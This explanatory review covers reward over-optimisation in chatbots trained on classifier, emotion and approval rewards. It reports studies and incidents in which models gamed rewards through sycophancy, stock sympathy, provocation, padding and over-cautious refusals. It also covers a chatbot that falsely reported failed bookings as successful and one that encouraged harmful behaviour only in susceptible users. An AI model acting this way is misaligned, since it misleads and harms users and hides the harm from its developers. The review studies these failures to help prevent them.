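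A tactful person might also wait before disagreeing, which would fit Huang and colleagues' view that a user's needs change during a conversation. The chatbot could first reply, "I'm so sorry. Did you have any warning?" and return to what the user said about immigrants once the user had calmed down. A reward that scores each reply separately might penalise the first one for leaving the hatred unanswered.

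## How do chatbots game these rewards?

Training a chatbot against a classifier reward usually improves its replies at first, but with enough training the replies can get worse while the score keeps rising. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

### Why training finds a classifier's errors

Developers test a classifier on text similar to its training data. A hate detector that correctly classifies 95 per cent of online comments may be about as accurate on a chatbot's replies at the start of training, if they resemble those comments. Reinforcement learning then favors replies that the detector rates better than it should, and the chatbot starts to produce kinds of text that nobody has tested the detector on.

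Part of the problem is ordinary noise, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, describe with a simple model. Suppose the measured reward is the true reward plus an independent error, and both follow a normal distribution. When training selects replies with a high measured reward, their true reward rises by less:

expected true gain = measured gain × V(true) / [V(true) + V(error)]

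If the errors in the measured reward have a quarter of the variance of the true reward, a reply that scores 1 point above the mean has a true reward 0.8 points above the mean, on average. This kind of noise wastes some training but can't make the replies worse, because the true reward still rises with the measured one.

Replies get worse when a higher score no longer means a better reply. In Gao and colleagues' example, longer answers are always better in the training data, so the reward model learns to give them higher scores. Once answers are longer than any in the data, extra words no longer improve them but still raise the score. An emotion classifier could make the same mistake with sympathy. If "I'm so sorry" usually appears in good replies, a reply that contains it five times may score higher than one that contains it once.

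### A curve that rises and falls

Asking people to judge a chatbot throughout training would be expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in their place. Its score counted as the true reward. It chose the better text in 100,000 pairs, and smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from 90,000 of those choices. The researchers then used PPO to train a language model to raise a small model's score. The true reward rose and then fell, following the curve

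R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model, and α and β are constants that the researchers fitted to their results. A larger α means training improves the replies faster, and a larger β means the small model's errors undo the improvement sooner. The weight of the KL penalty is also written β, but it is a different quantity, and most of these runs had no KL penalty.

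The slope of the curve is α − β log d − β, so the true reward peaks where log d = α/β − 1. At the peak it equals β times d. It is back at its starting level where log d = α/β, which is 2.72 times the value of d at the peak and 7.4 times the KL divergence. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.4, the curve looks like this:

| KL divergence (nats) | True reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.45 |
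| 9 | 1.68 |
| 20 | 1.79 (peak) |
| 49 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 0.79 |
| 148 | About 0 |

A developer who stopped at 9 nats would get 94 per cent of the best possible improvement with less than half the KL divergence, whereas one who stopped very late could lose all of the improvement.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the chatbot could train for longer before its replies got worse. More data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Making the chatbot five times larger hardly changed the KL divergence at which its replies were best.

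Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their curve leaves out one source of error, the gap between what labelers choose and what people want. The experiment couldn't measure this gap because it used a reward model in place of people. It also didn't include hate detectors or emotion classifiers. A similar rise and fall seems likely for them, but their values of α and β are unknown.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the problem persists in DPO and similar methods, which train chatbots without a reward model. The study used GPT-4's preferences as the measure of true quality, and the same formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve.

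Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one for the improvement a developer can achieve:

improvement ∝ √min(log M, K)

Moving a chatbot further from its reference model brings no benefit and risks over-optimisation once the KL divergence the developer allows exceeds roughly log M, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. The logarithm appears because training resembles picking the best of many random draws, and the best of N draws from a normal distribution improves only with √log N. If we ignore how much of the data is relevant to a given prompt, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M, and so the useful KL divergence, but raises the achievable improvement by only about 41 per cent.

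The rule fitted Aouad and colleagues' experiments closely. They used up to 300,000 comparisons and a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. They optimised by picking the best of many replies or reweighting reply probabilities, so the rule still needs testing with PPO or GRPO.

### Learning from users' reactions

Experiments with real users show how a chatbot can improve its measured reward while people like it less. In *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) recorded about 46,000 exchanges between people and more than 40 chatbots. From the text, they computed possible rewards such as the user's laughter, the user's positive sentiment and the chatbot's own positive sentiment. They kept the measures that were higher for replies users had upvoted, and conversation length was not among them.

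The new chatbots learned only from these recordings. A network estimated how much future reward would follow each possible next word, and the chatbot chose words with high estimates. If the recordings contained few examples of a word in a similar position, its estimate could be far too high, which would lead the chatbot to choose that word. The mechanism is the same as before, except that the errors are in the estimate of future reward.

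Eighty online workers then chatted with the resulting chatbots and rated them from 1 to 7 on five qualities, giving a total score between 5 and 35. In the last column, zero is an average reaction, and higher numbers mean that users' messages earned more reward.

| Chatbot | Total rating | Variety | Users' measured reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 16.03 | 4.05 | −0.04 |
| Reward only | 8.70 | 1.15 | 0.01 |
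| Reward only, with cautious estimates | 9.38 | 1.60 | −0.12 |
| Reward with KL control | 12.18 | 2.65 | 0.10 |
| Reward with KL control, second version | 11.30 | 2.30 | 0.25 |

Training on the reward alone nearly halved users' ratings. KL control, a form of KL penalty, recovered about half of the loss. Both chatbots with KL control scored better than the starting model on measured user reactions, but users rated them much lower. Users were writing the kind of message that earns reward while thinking less of the conversation. In one exchange, a chatbot wished the user a great day and the user thanked it warmly. The chatbot then said twice in one sentence that it was excited.

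Jaques and colleagues also used KL control to train eight chatbots, each on a single reward. All eight had lower average ratings than the starting model. The chatbot rewarded for avoiding repetition had the highest of the eight, at 15.48, and may have been no worse than the starting model, given a margin of error of about 2 points. The chatbot rewarded for its own positive sentiment had the lowest, at 12.05, a drop well outside the margins of error. Its users had the most positive measured reactions of the eight groups, but they rated its variety at 1.88. The chatbot rewarded for the user's sentiment had an average rating of 14.40.

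A lack of data may also help explain these losses. Jaques and colleagues suspect that, with so little of it, the chatbots settled on the few kinds of exchange that had earned high rewards in the recordings. Saleh and colleagues' chatbots, which held new conversations during training, lost much less when rewarded for positive sentiment.

### Provoking people into answering

A user who keeps replying may be enjoying the conversation or may be angry. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2023) tested what happens when a chatbot is designed to get more replies from users. The team used 3.1 million replies from a public version of BlenderBot to train classifiers that predicted how users would respond to each one. Their system then generated 20 candidate replies and sent the one with the highest score, without using reinforcement learning.

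Crowdworkers compared the chosen replies with BlenderBot's usual ones, and GPT-3.5 checked them for unwanted behaviour. "Lead" is the percentage of comparisons won minus the percentage lost.

| What the classifier predicted | Lead | Controversial | Unfriendly | Seeks information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (usual BlenderBot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% | 32.5% |
| The user replies | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% | 47.5% |
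| The user writes at least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% | 46.0% |
| The user writes at least 5 words with positive sentiment | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% | 41.0% |
| The user writes at least 5 words and sounds joyful | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% | 49.0% |

Selecting for replies that got any response made controversial replies more common, possibly because they provoke people into answering. Selecting for joy halved them. The percentages differ by multiples of half a point, which suggests about 200 replies per system. If so, the rise in unfriendly replies from 9.0 to 12.5 per cent is only seven replies and could be chance. The halving of controversial replies is less likely to be chance.

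Picking the best of 20 replies is mild optimisation. By a standard formula, log n − (n − 1)/n, it moves the chatbot only about 2 nats from its original behaviour. Reinforcement learning with the same classifiers could move it much further, and Pang and colleagues warn that this might need safeguards against reward gaming.

The replies selected for long answers had the largest lead, although more of them were unfriendly. People who compare single replies may therefore miss a problem that grows over a conversation. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that avoiding controversy could also stop a chatbot from discussing an injustice or a bad day with someone who wants to.

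### A more accurate model that was easier to fool

A reward model's accuracy on a test may be a poor predictor of how well it holds up during training. The evidence comes from *Echo-N1* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which trained a 32-billion-parameter companion chatbot with two reward models. One assessed whether a reply was more empathetic than a reference reply, and the other assessed whether it sounded human.

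The empathy judge was a language model that wrote out its reasoning before choosing between two replies. It got credit only if it chose correctly with the replies in both orders, so random guessing would score 25 per cent. On conversations labeled by the annotators who had supplied its training data, it scored 93.3 per cent. When the replies came from a different language model, Kimi-K2, it scored 69.0 per cent. The lower score probably better reflects the judge's reliability during reinforcement learning, because the chatbot's replies keep changing.

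Zhang and colleagues rewarded this judge for its reasoning as well as its verdict:

reward = process score × verdict score

The verdict score is 1 for a correct choice and 0 for a wrong one. The process score runs from 0 to 1 and depends on how many of the key reasoning steps the judge included and whether it followed the required format. A correct choice with half the expected reasoning might receive 0.5, while a wrong choice receives 0 whatever the reasoning. A judge can pick the better of two replies by luck or from superficial style, and the process score reduces the reward for such picks.

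Without the process score, the reward quickly reached its maximum and accuracy on held-out examples then fell, whereas accuracy improved steadily when the score was included. The paper presents the formula as part of training the judge, so these results most likely show over-optimisation in the judge, before it had scored any of the chatbot's replies.

The researchers also fine-tuned WorldPM, a 72-billion-parameter reward model that gives each reply a single number, on the same preference data. It scored higher than the reasoning judge on both familiar data (98.0 per cent) and unfamiliar data (78.3 per cent). But when the researchers used it to reward the chatbot, the chatbot's replies grew to the maximum permitted length within a few training steps. The preferred replies in the data had usually been longer, and WorldPM had learned to rely on length.

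Comparing each reply with a good reference reply, instead of scoring it alone, delayed the start of the gaming from about 3,000 training samples to about 4,000. Giving a reward of 0 or 1 instead of a continuous score also delayed it. With the reasoning judge, the reward rose steadily and the researchers saw no such collapse. That comparison isn't entirely fair to WorldPM, because the reasoning judge always used reference replies, gave 0-or-1 rewards, and worked alongside the second judge.

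The second judge's test results were also misleading. A version that read only the reply identified human writing with 90.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 89.5 per cent for a version that also read the conversation. On a set of examples chosen to fool judges, the reply-only version scored 90.6 per cent and the other scored 31.3 per cent. But training against the reply-only version produced natural-sounding replies that made no sense in context, so the researchers used the version that read the conversation.

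### Which reward invites which exploit

Chatbots add stock sympathy when a judge rewards replies for being harmless and caring. *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes chatbots trained on a language model's judgements of which reply better fits written principles. When overtrained, they added phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their answers to hostile prompts. One reply called white superiority false and deeply harmful, then told the user they were valued and worthy exactly as they were.

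A later experiment in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) shows the same drift over time. It tracked a model's answer to a question about choosing between limitless power and immortality. As training went on, the answer began to include thanks for asking, advice to consult doctors, lawyers and counsellors, and an offer of mental health resources. Performance seemed best at about step 250. The researchers suspect that the model later got worse because the data behind its reward included no examples of helpfulness.

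Formulaic sympathy is still common. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) finds that six language models from three families follow the same template. They paraphrase the user's message and validate the feeling, then alternate between advice and references to the user's situation. People often rate such replies as more empathetic than human ones. The study doesn't trace the template to a particular reward, but if raters like it, a reward model trained on their preferences will probably score it highly.

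Rewards that only penalise harm produce bland responses, such as the stock request for clarification in Villate-Castillo and colleagues' experiment and the near-total refusals in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*. General preference models can also cause blandness. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) lists over-cautious refusals among its examples of reward gaming, along with needlessly long answers.

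A model can raise its reward by writing more whenever longer text has more chances to contain something the judge scores highly. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), a small language-model judge rewarded a model for writing realistic conversation. The model learned to write implausibly long monologues, repeat what the other speaker had said and ask needless questions. It also put several possible replies in parentheses, so that at least one might score well. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) reports a similar trick in a model that names emotions rather than holding conversations. It listed many emotion words because each extra word was another chance of a match.

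The table matches each exploit with a reward that invites it and a remedy that researchers have tried.

| Exploit | Reward that invites it | Remedy and result |
|---|---|---|
| Stock sympathy | Harmlessness, judged by a language model | Rewriting the principles seemed to help (*Constitutional AI*) |
| Blandness and refusals | Safety alone | Adding a helpfulness score made refusals rare (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*) |
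| Constant cheer | Positive sentiment of the chatbot's own reply | Rewarding the user's sentiment gave a rating of 14.40 instead of 12.05 (Jaques and colleagues) |
| Provocation | Any further message from the user | Selecting for joyful messages gave 8.5% controversial replies instead of 24.5% (Pang and colleagues) |
| Needless questions | Any further message from the user | Selecting for joyful messages did not help (Pang and colleagues) |
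| Excessive length | A reward model that learned to prefer long replies | Comparison with a reference reply delayed it (Zhang and colleagues) |

### How well do the defences work?

The simplest response to an exploit is to penalise it directly. *AffectGPT-RL* multiplies the reward by a factor that shrinks as the model's list of emotions grows beyond the correct length. If the correct answer has three words and the model gives nine, one version of the factor is 3/9, or 0.33, and a harsher version is 1/(9 − 3 + 1), or 0.14. This kind of penalty covers only the exploit its designer has noticed. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, filters and a length-based reward stopped some tricks but led to new ones. With DPO-style training, a correction for length didn't reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

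A KL penalty limits every kind of change to the model, so it covers exploits that nobody has foreseen but also restricts good changes. Of the automatic defences, it has the strongest evidence, including the 3.5 points it restored in Jaques and colleagues' ratings. In Gao and colleagues' runs, the true reward depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point, whatever the strength of the penalty, so the penalty acted like stopping the training early. They caution that this finding may be sensitive to their training settings. Jaques and colleagues didn't test early stopping, which might have protected their chatbots just as well.

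Using several rewards helps when an exploit that raises one lowers another, as when refusals lowered the helpfulness score. It doesn't help when the same exploit raises them all, as a warm, generic reply could do with rewards for low toxicity, positive sentiment and empathy. One kind of reply may also satisfy all of RLVER's varied simulated users.

An ensemble uses several models to estimate the same reward and takes their average or, more cautiously, their lowest score. Suppose three detectors give a meaningless string of compliments scores of +3, 0 and −1. The average, 0.67, would still reward the string, but the lowest score would penalise it. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier work in which ensembles and cautious scoring reduced over-optimisation. The nearest test in dialogue comes from Jaques and colleagues, who ran one network several times with random parts switched off and kept the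 lowest estimate (the "cautious estimates" row in their table). This raised the rating only from 8.70 to 9.38, within the margin of error. Separately trained models might do better, but hate detectors trained on the same comments would probably share many errors, including those about dialect.

Retraining the reward model deals with the cause, because the model learns from the text the chatbot now writes. Gao and colleagues predict from their curve that if a developer splits the same total distance d into k rounds and trains a fresh reward model for each, the final true reward rises by β · d · log k. In the example with α = 1 and β = 0.4, using four rounds to reach the peak distance would add about 2.5 to the reward of 1.79. The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. The researchers tested neither assumption. Retraining also does nothing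 about ordinary noise. Dai and colleagues improved a chatbot over three rounds with fresh human judgements, but they also made other changes, so retraining may not explain all of the improvement. A developer who relies on someone else's detector can't retrain it.

A grader that plays no part in training can at least reveal gaming. The tricks in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* worked less well on Claude 4.5 Opus, a stronger model that the researchers had left out of training because of its cost. If the training judge's score rises while the separate grader's score stays flat, the developer knows to stop. But not every strong model is a reliable grader. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were right only 44 and 42 per cent of the time when asked whether a line of dialogue came from a person. When the researchers used a leading model's verdict as the reward, the reward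 kept rising while the chatbot's output became strange.

Human checks provide the most convincing evidence of gaming in these studies. Jaques and colleagues' cheerful chatbot would have looked like a success without its users' ratings, because their messages were so positive. Language models are a poor substitute for these checks. In Pang and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5 agreed with experts more than 90 per cent of the time on simple questions, such as whether a reply was unfriendly, but it often disagreed with them about which of two replies was better.

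Human checks also have to last long enough to expose templated replies. A user may like such a reply at first and find it hollow only after receiving it for every problem. Jaques and colleagues required at least six turns of conversation before users could rate a chatbot. Huang and colleagues recommend continued monitoring after release, because a reward that adapts to each user's needs can make a chatbot more persuasive as well as more supportive.

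## Does rewarding good feeling make a chatbot less truthful?

Rewarding a chatbot with scores from an emotion classifier could train it to mislead people, even if the classifier never made a mistake, because the reward would depend only on how the user feels after the reply.

Suppose a user writes, "I've had chest pains since Monday and I'm scared. It's just stress, isn't it?" The chatbot could answer, "Yes, it's only stress, and you're coping so well," or "It might be stress, but chest pain needs checking today. Could someone go with you?" Suppose also that the classifier correctly measures the user's relief, scoring it 0.8 after the first reply and 0.4 after the second. If the reward uses only these scores and ignores the danger, training at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of the first reply over the second by e⁴, or about 55. Two replies that started out equally likely end up at about 98 to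 2.

The reward doesn't penalize flattery either, and praise became much more frequent during RLVER's training. It also doesn't penalize dependence. Someone who talks to a chatbot every night instead of calling friends may feel better after each conversation but be lonelier a year later.

### Warm models make more mistakes

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether a warmer style makes language models less accurate. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite ChatGPT's replies in 1,617 conversations with people so that they sounded warmer but kept the same facts. They then used supervised fine-tuning, which involves no reward, to train five models to imitate the rewritten replies: GPT-4o, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and two Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

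The warm models got more answers wrong than the originals on all four tests. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions about common misconceptions, 5.4 on a test of resistance to conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The abstract mentions increases of 10 to 30 points, but the average on unaltered questions was about 7 points.

The gap between warm and original models changed when the researchers added a personal remark to the question.

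| What the user added | Extra errors by the warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration for the chatbot, or deference to it | 5.2 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Sadness widened the gap more than any other single emotion, while anger and happiness made no significant difference. This matters for emotion rewards because a chatbot can earn the most reward by comforting sad users. Agreeing with a user's false belief is a form of sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. A chatbot can also fail to correct a false belief without agreeing outright. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) gives the example of the myth that coughing prevents a heart attack. Most models call it a hoax, but a warm one might call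 coughing "an interesting response".

The warm models kept most of their general abilities. They did about as well as the originals in mathematics and refused about as many harmful requests. Only the smallest Llama scored lower on a test of broad knowledge, by 8.6 points. Warm replies were also shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

As a further check, Ibrahim and colleagues trained "cold" versions of three models on the same conversations, rewritten in a direct and neutral style. Their error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above those of the original models to 13 below. The cold models made significantly fewer errors than the warm ones in 79 per cent of the conditions tested. An earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), included cold versions of only two models.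 The published version added GPT-4o, but its cold training used a different learning-rate setting from its warm training.

These results suggest that an emotion reward could harm truthfulness more than imitation did. GPT-4o had instructions to preserve the facts when it rewrote the replies, whereas an emotion reward favors whatever makes the user feel better. But the experiment can't show how large the effect would be under reinforcement learning, where a KL penalty or a second reward might limit it. The researchers also compared only 50 rewritten messages with the originals. If GPT-4o softened some corrections, the models may have learned vagueness from the data along with warmth.

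### Was warmth the cause?

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that much of the damage comes from the retraining itself. They rebuilt the dataset with 15,870 conversations and trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on ChatGPT's original replies and, separately, on warm rewrites. Averaged over the three models and the tests of general knowledge, misconceptions and medicine, accuracy fell by 6.3 points with the original replies and 5.9 points with the warm ones, so warmth did no extra harm on average.

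This finding and the results for cold models could both be right, though they seem to conflict. Ibrahim and colleagues' cold versions had 32 billion parameters or more, and small models may lose accuracy whatever the tone of their training data. Shi and colleagues also used multiple-choice questions and exact-match scoring, which can count a correct but chatty answer as wrong, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues had GPT-4o read free-text answers. To resolve the conflict, researchers would need to train warm, cold and unaltered versions of both small and large models and give them all the same tests.

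Shi and colleagues also ran a small reinforcement learning experiment, in which they trained Qwen2.5-7B with PERM's empathy reward. This is the most direct evidence on emotion rewards. The test of honesty under pressure checks whether a model contradicts its own beliefs when a request pushes it to, such as one for an article claiming that astronauts never landed on the Moon.

| Test | Before training | After training |
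|---|---|---|
| Empathy in counselling replies, 1 to 5 | 3.59 | 3.92 |
| General knowledge | 35% | 29% |
| Honesty under pressure | 26% | 20% |
| Common misconceptions | 77% | 77% |
| Medical questions | 61% | 63% |
| Mathematics | 87% | 87% |

Empathy rose while general knowledge and honesty fell, but this was a single run with no comparison model trained on a neutral reward. The drop in general knowledge was about 30 of 500 questions, which is probably more than chance. The drop in honesty was about 8 of 125 and could easily be chance.

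PERM's bystander score is supposed to penalise factual errors, yet it didn't prevent the loss. The judge had no reference answers to check replies against. The training conversations were also about people's feelings and experiences, so the replies probably contained few factual errors to penalise.

### OpenAI's withdrawn update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT too eager to please, and it began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

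The update had added a reward for user approval, based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI's account doesn't mention an emotion classifier, so the episode is only indirect evidence about emotion rewards. But the two kinds of reward share a weakness, because whatever makes people feel good about a reply may also make them approve of it.

The ratings may not have been the only cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI had judged each change beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that the ratings probably made the problem worse. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

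OpenAI's tests before the release had mostly looked good. The small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, but their approval was weak evidence of quality because training had rewarded the model for earning approval. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the model because users had reacted well.

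When the problem became clear, OpenAI first changed the model's standing instructions, then spent about 24 hours restoring the earlier version. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and block a launch over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if users liked the model. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early. OpenAI's account doesn't quantify how much each change in the update contributed to the sycophancy, so outsiders can't tell how much came from the ratings.

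### Harm that averages hide

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had already tested a reward for approval. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct over several rounds of conversations in which language models played the users and rated the replies. The users wanted to talk about a personal problem, book a trip, get advice on a risky choice or discuss politics.

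At first, the researchers had all the simulated users give ratings that a chatbot could raise by behaving badly, and within a few rounds the chatbot was doing so. In the booking conversations, for example, the booking tool always failed, and the chatbot learned to say it had worked.

The researchers then made only 2 per cent of users susceptible in the conversations about personal problems. These users' background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving other users appropriate advice. It still singled them out when the descriptions did not mention gullibility. Someone who read 100 random conversations would have a 13 per cent chance of finding no susceptible users.

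Hate detection is unlikely to catch this problem, because a friendly reply can encourage someone to harm themselves without using hostile words. Even when all users were susceptible, training often had no effect on toxicity scores for RealToxicityPrompts or on standard tests of sycophancy. When only 2 per cent were susceptible, the trained chatbot's scores did not differ from the original's.

The remedies worked only partly. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75 per cent of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the conversations about personal problems, but it improved the chatbot's test scores, which could give a developer false confidence. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking conversations, however, the chatbot then learned to talk people out of their trips, and the filter often missed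 this.

Williams and colleagues did not test real users, so they can't say how common such ratings are. They argue that even a small susceptible minority would be enough to cause the problem.

The chatbot in that experiment could tell from a user's description whom to target. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) examines chatbots rewarded for satisfying users whose wish for validation is hidden. Only some of these users are at fault in the situations they describe. Training made the chatbots more willing to side with all of them, although the chatbots could still distinguish those at fault from those who weren't.

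Suppose a chatbot scores how justified each user seems. Users who are not at fault average +1 and those at fault average −1, both with a standard deviation of 1. If the chatbot tells everyone who scores above 0 that they were right, it sides with 84 per cent of the blameless users and 16 per cent of those at fault. If training lowers the threshold to −1, these figures rise to 98 and 50 per cent, even though the scores separate the two groups as well as before.

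### Training for warmth and accuracy together

Ibrahim and colleagues don't claim that every way of making a chatbot warm reduces its accuracy. They suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists. Later experiments support the idea that a chatbot can be both warm and accurate, up to a point.

Shi and colleagues first changed only the instructions given to two models. In a minimal prompt, they asked for direct answers, and in another they asked the model to write like the user's closest friend. In a third, they put accuracy first and allowed warmth only where it wouldn't compromise the answer.

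| Model and prompt | Honesty under pressure | General knowledge | Empathy, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, minimal | 12% | 73% | 3.67 |
| GPT-4o-mini, always warm | 44% | 62% | 4.34 |
| GPT-4o-mini, accuracy first | 66% | 73% | 3.79 |
| Llama 8B, minimal | 50% | 66% | 3.47 |
| Llama 8B, always warm | 38% | 69% | 4.67 |
| Llama 8B, accuracy first | 85% | 68% | 3.78 |

GPT-4o-mini and Llama were much more honest and slightly more empathetic with a prompt that put accuracy first than with the minimal prompt. But they were far less empathetic than with the always-warm prompt, so developers who want a very warm chatbot may still face a trade-off. Even with the accuracy-first prompt, GPT-4o-mini gave the sycophantic answer in 89 per cent of cases on a separate test, and Llama did so in 77 per cent.

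Shi and colleagues then trained three models on 4,803 examples chosen to suit the tests. They trained one version of each model to be warm in every reply and another to match its tone to the task: direct for mathematics, firm for correcting mistakes, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. Scores for general knowledge and resistance to misconceptions changed by no more than 4 points in either version.

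Honesty under pressure did depend on tone. It fell by 23, 9 and 13 points in the three models that were always warm. When the tone was matched to the task, it fell by 8 and 6 points in two models and rose by 20 in the third. Despite the paper's title, these results suggest that constant warmth can make a model less honest. Matching the tone to the task lessened this effect, but it raised empathy only slightly in two models and lowered it in the third.

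The training examples also affect whether a warm chatbot refuses harmful requests. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that training Qwen2.5-7B on EmpatheticDialogues raised the share of harmful requests it complied with from 40 to 75 per cent. They then rewrote other conversations to make the users blunt and sceptical and the chatbot warm and calming. All four models trained on these conversations became warmer and complied with fewer harmful requests than before training.

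Scores on a test of broad knowledge fell modestly, and Cheung and Yang didn't check whether the models corrected false beliefs. In one of their examples of a safe reply, the chatbot avoids harm dishonestly, by saying it isn't sure what the user means when the request is clear.

Research on language models' internal activity also suggests that training could, in principle, reduce false agreement without making a chatbot reluctant to agree with a user who is right. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) found that sycophantic agreement, sycophantic praise and genuine agreement each had a distinct pattern of activity, which the researchers could strengthen or weaken without affecting the other two.

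### Measuring flattery and reliance

Many conversations about feelings have no correct answer, so a test of factual accuracy can't detect flattery in them. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) uses people's ratings instead. Across its studies, 877 people read conversations and rated the chatbot on uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Chatbots instructed to be highly sycophantic scored higher on all three.

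People who rated a chatbot as more sycophantic also tended to see it as more empathetic. Rewarding perceived empathy might therefore encourage flattery, although a correlation can't prove this. Penalizing the total sycophancy score, however, could make the chatbot colder. People viewed excitement favorably and obsequiousness unfavorably, so penalizing only obsequiousness might preserve more of its warmth.

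Emotional reliance is harder to measure because it develops over weeks and affects what people do away from the chatbot. In May 2025, OpenAI was researching reliance but did not yet use that research when deciding whether to release a model. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had also studied emotional use of ChatGPT in a randomised trial. Random assignment is important because lonely people may use a chatbot more, which can make the chatbot look like the cause of their loneliness.

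### Matching rewards to harms

No single addition to an emotion reward would address all these harms.

| Harm | Added reward or test | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| False reassurance and factual errors | Reward for answers that match a reference | Ibrahim and colleagues and Shi and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, but neither group tested it |
| Agreement with false beliefs | The same questions with and without the user's mistake | Revealed the warm models' extra errors (Ibrahim and colleagues) |
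| Flattery where no answer is correct | Human ratings of sycophancy | Identified chatbots told to flatter (*The Social Sycophancy Scale*) |
| Harm to a susceptible minority | Separate checks for each kind of user, in the situations used for training | General tests often missed the harm (Williams and colleagues) |
| Growing reliance | Randomised trials that follow users for weeks | A score for one conversation can't measure it |

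In the chest-pain example, a developer could add a reward of w for the medically sound reply. That reply would then get a higher total reward than the reassuring one whenever w was above 0.4. This works only if someone has supplied a correct answer, which isn't possible for a question like whether to forgive a friend.

A badly chosen penalty can make things worse. *AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users* (2026) proposes reducing the reward when a reply mirrors the user's emotion too closely:

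reward = helpfulness − 0.1 · max(0, similarity − 0.3)

Similarity compares the emotional tone of the user's message with that of the reply. A similarity of 0.9 would lower the chatbot's reward by 0.06. The paper's theoretical starting values are 0.1 and 0.3.

The penalty could stop a chatbot from reinforcing a user's anger, but it might also discourage sympathy. "I'm so sorry" is closer in tone to a grieving message than "You'll love choosing a new puppy!", so the sympathetic reply would probably lose more reward. In the chest-pain example, the cheerful false reassurance would probably avoid the penalty because its tone is unlike the user's fear.
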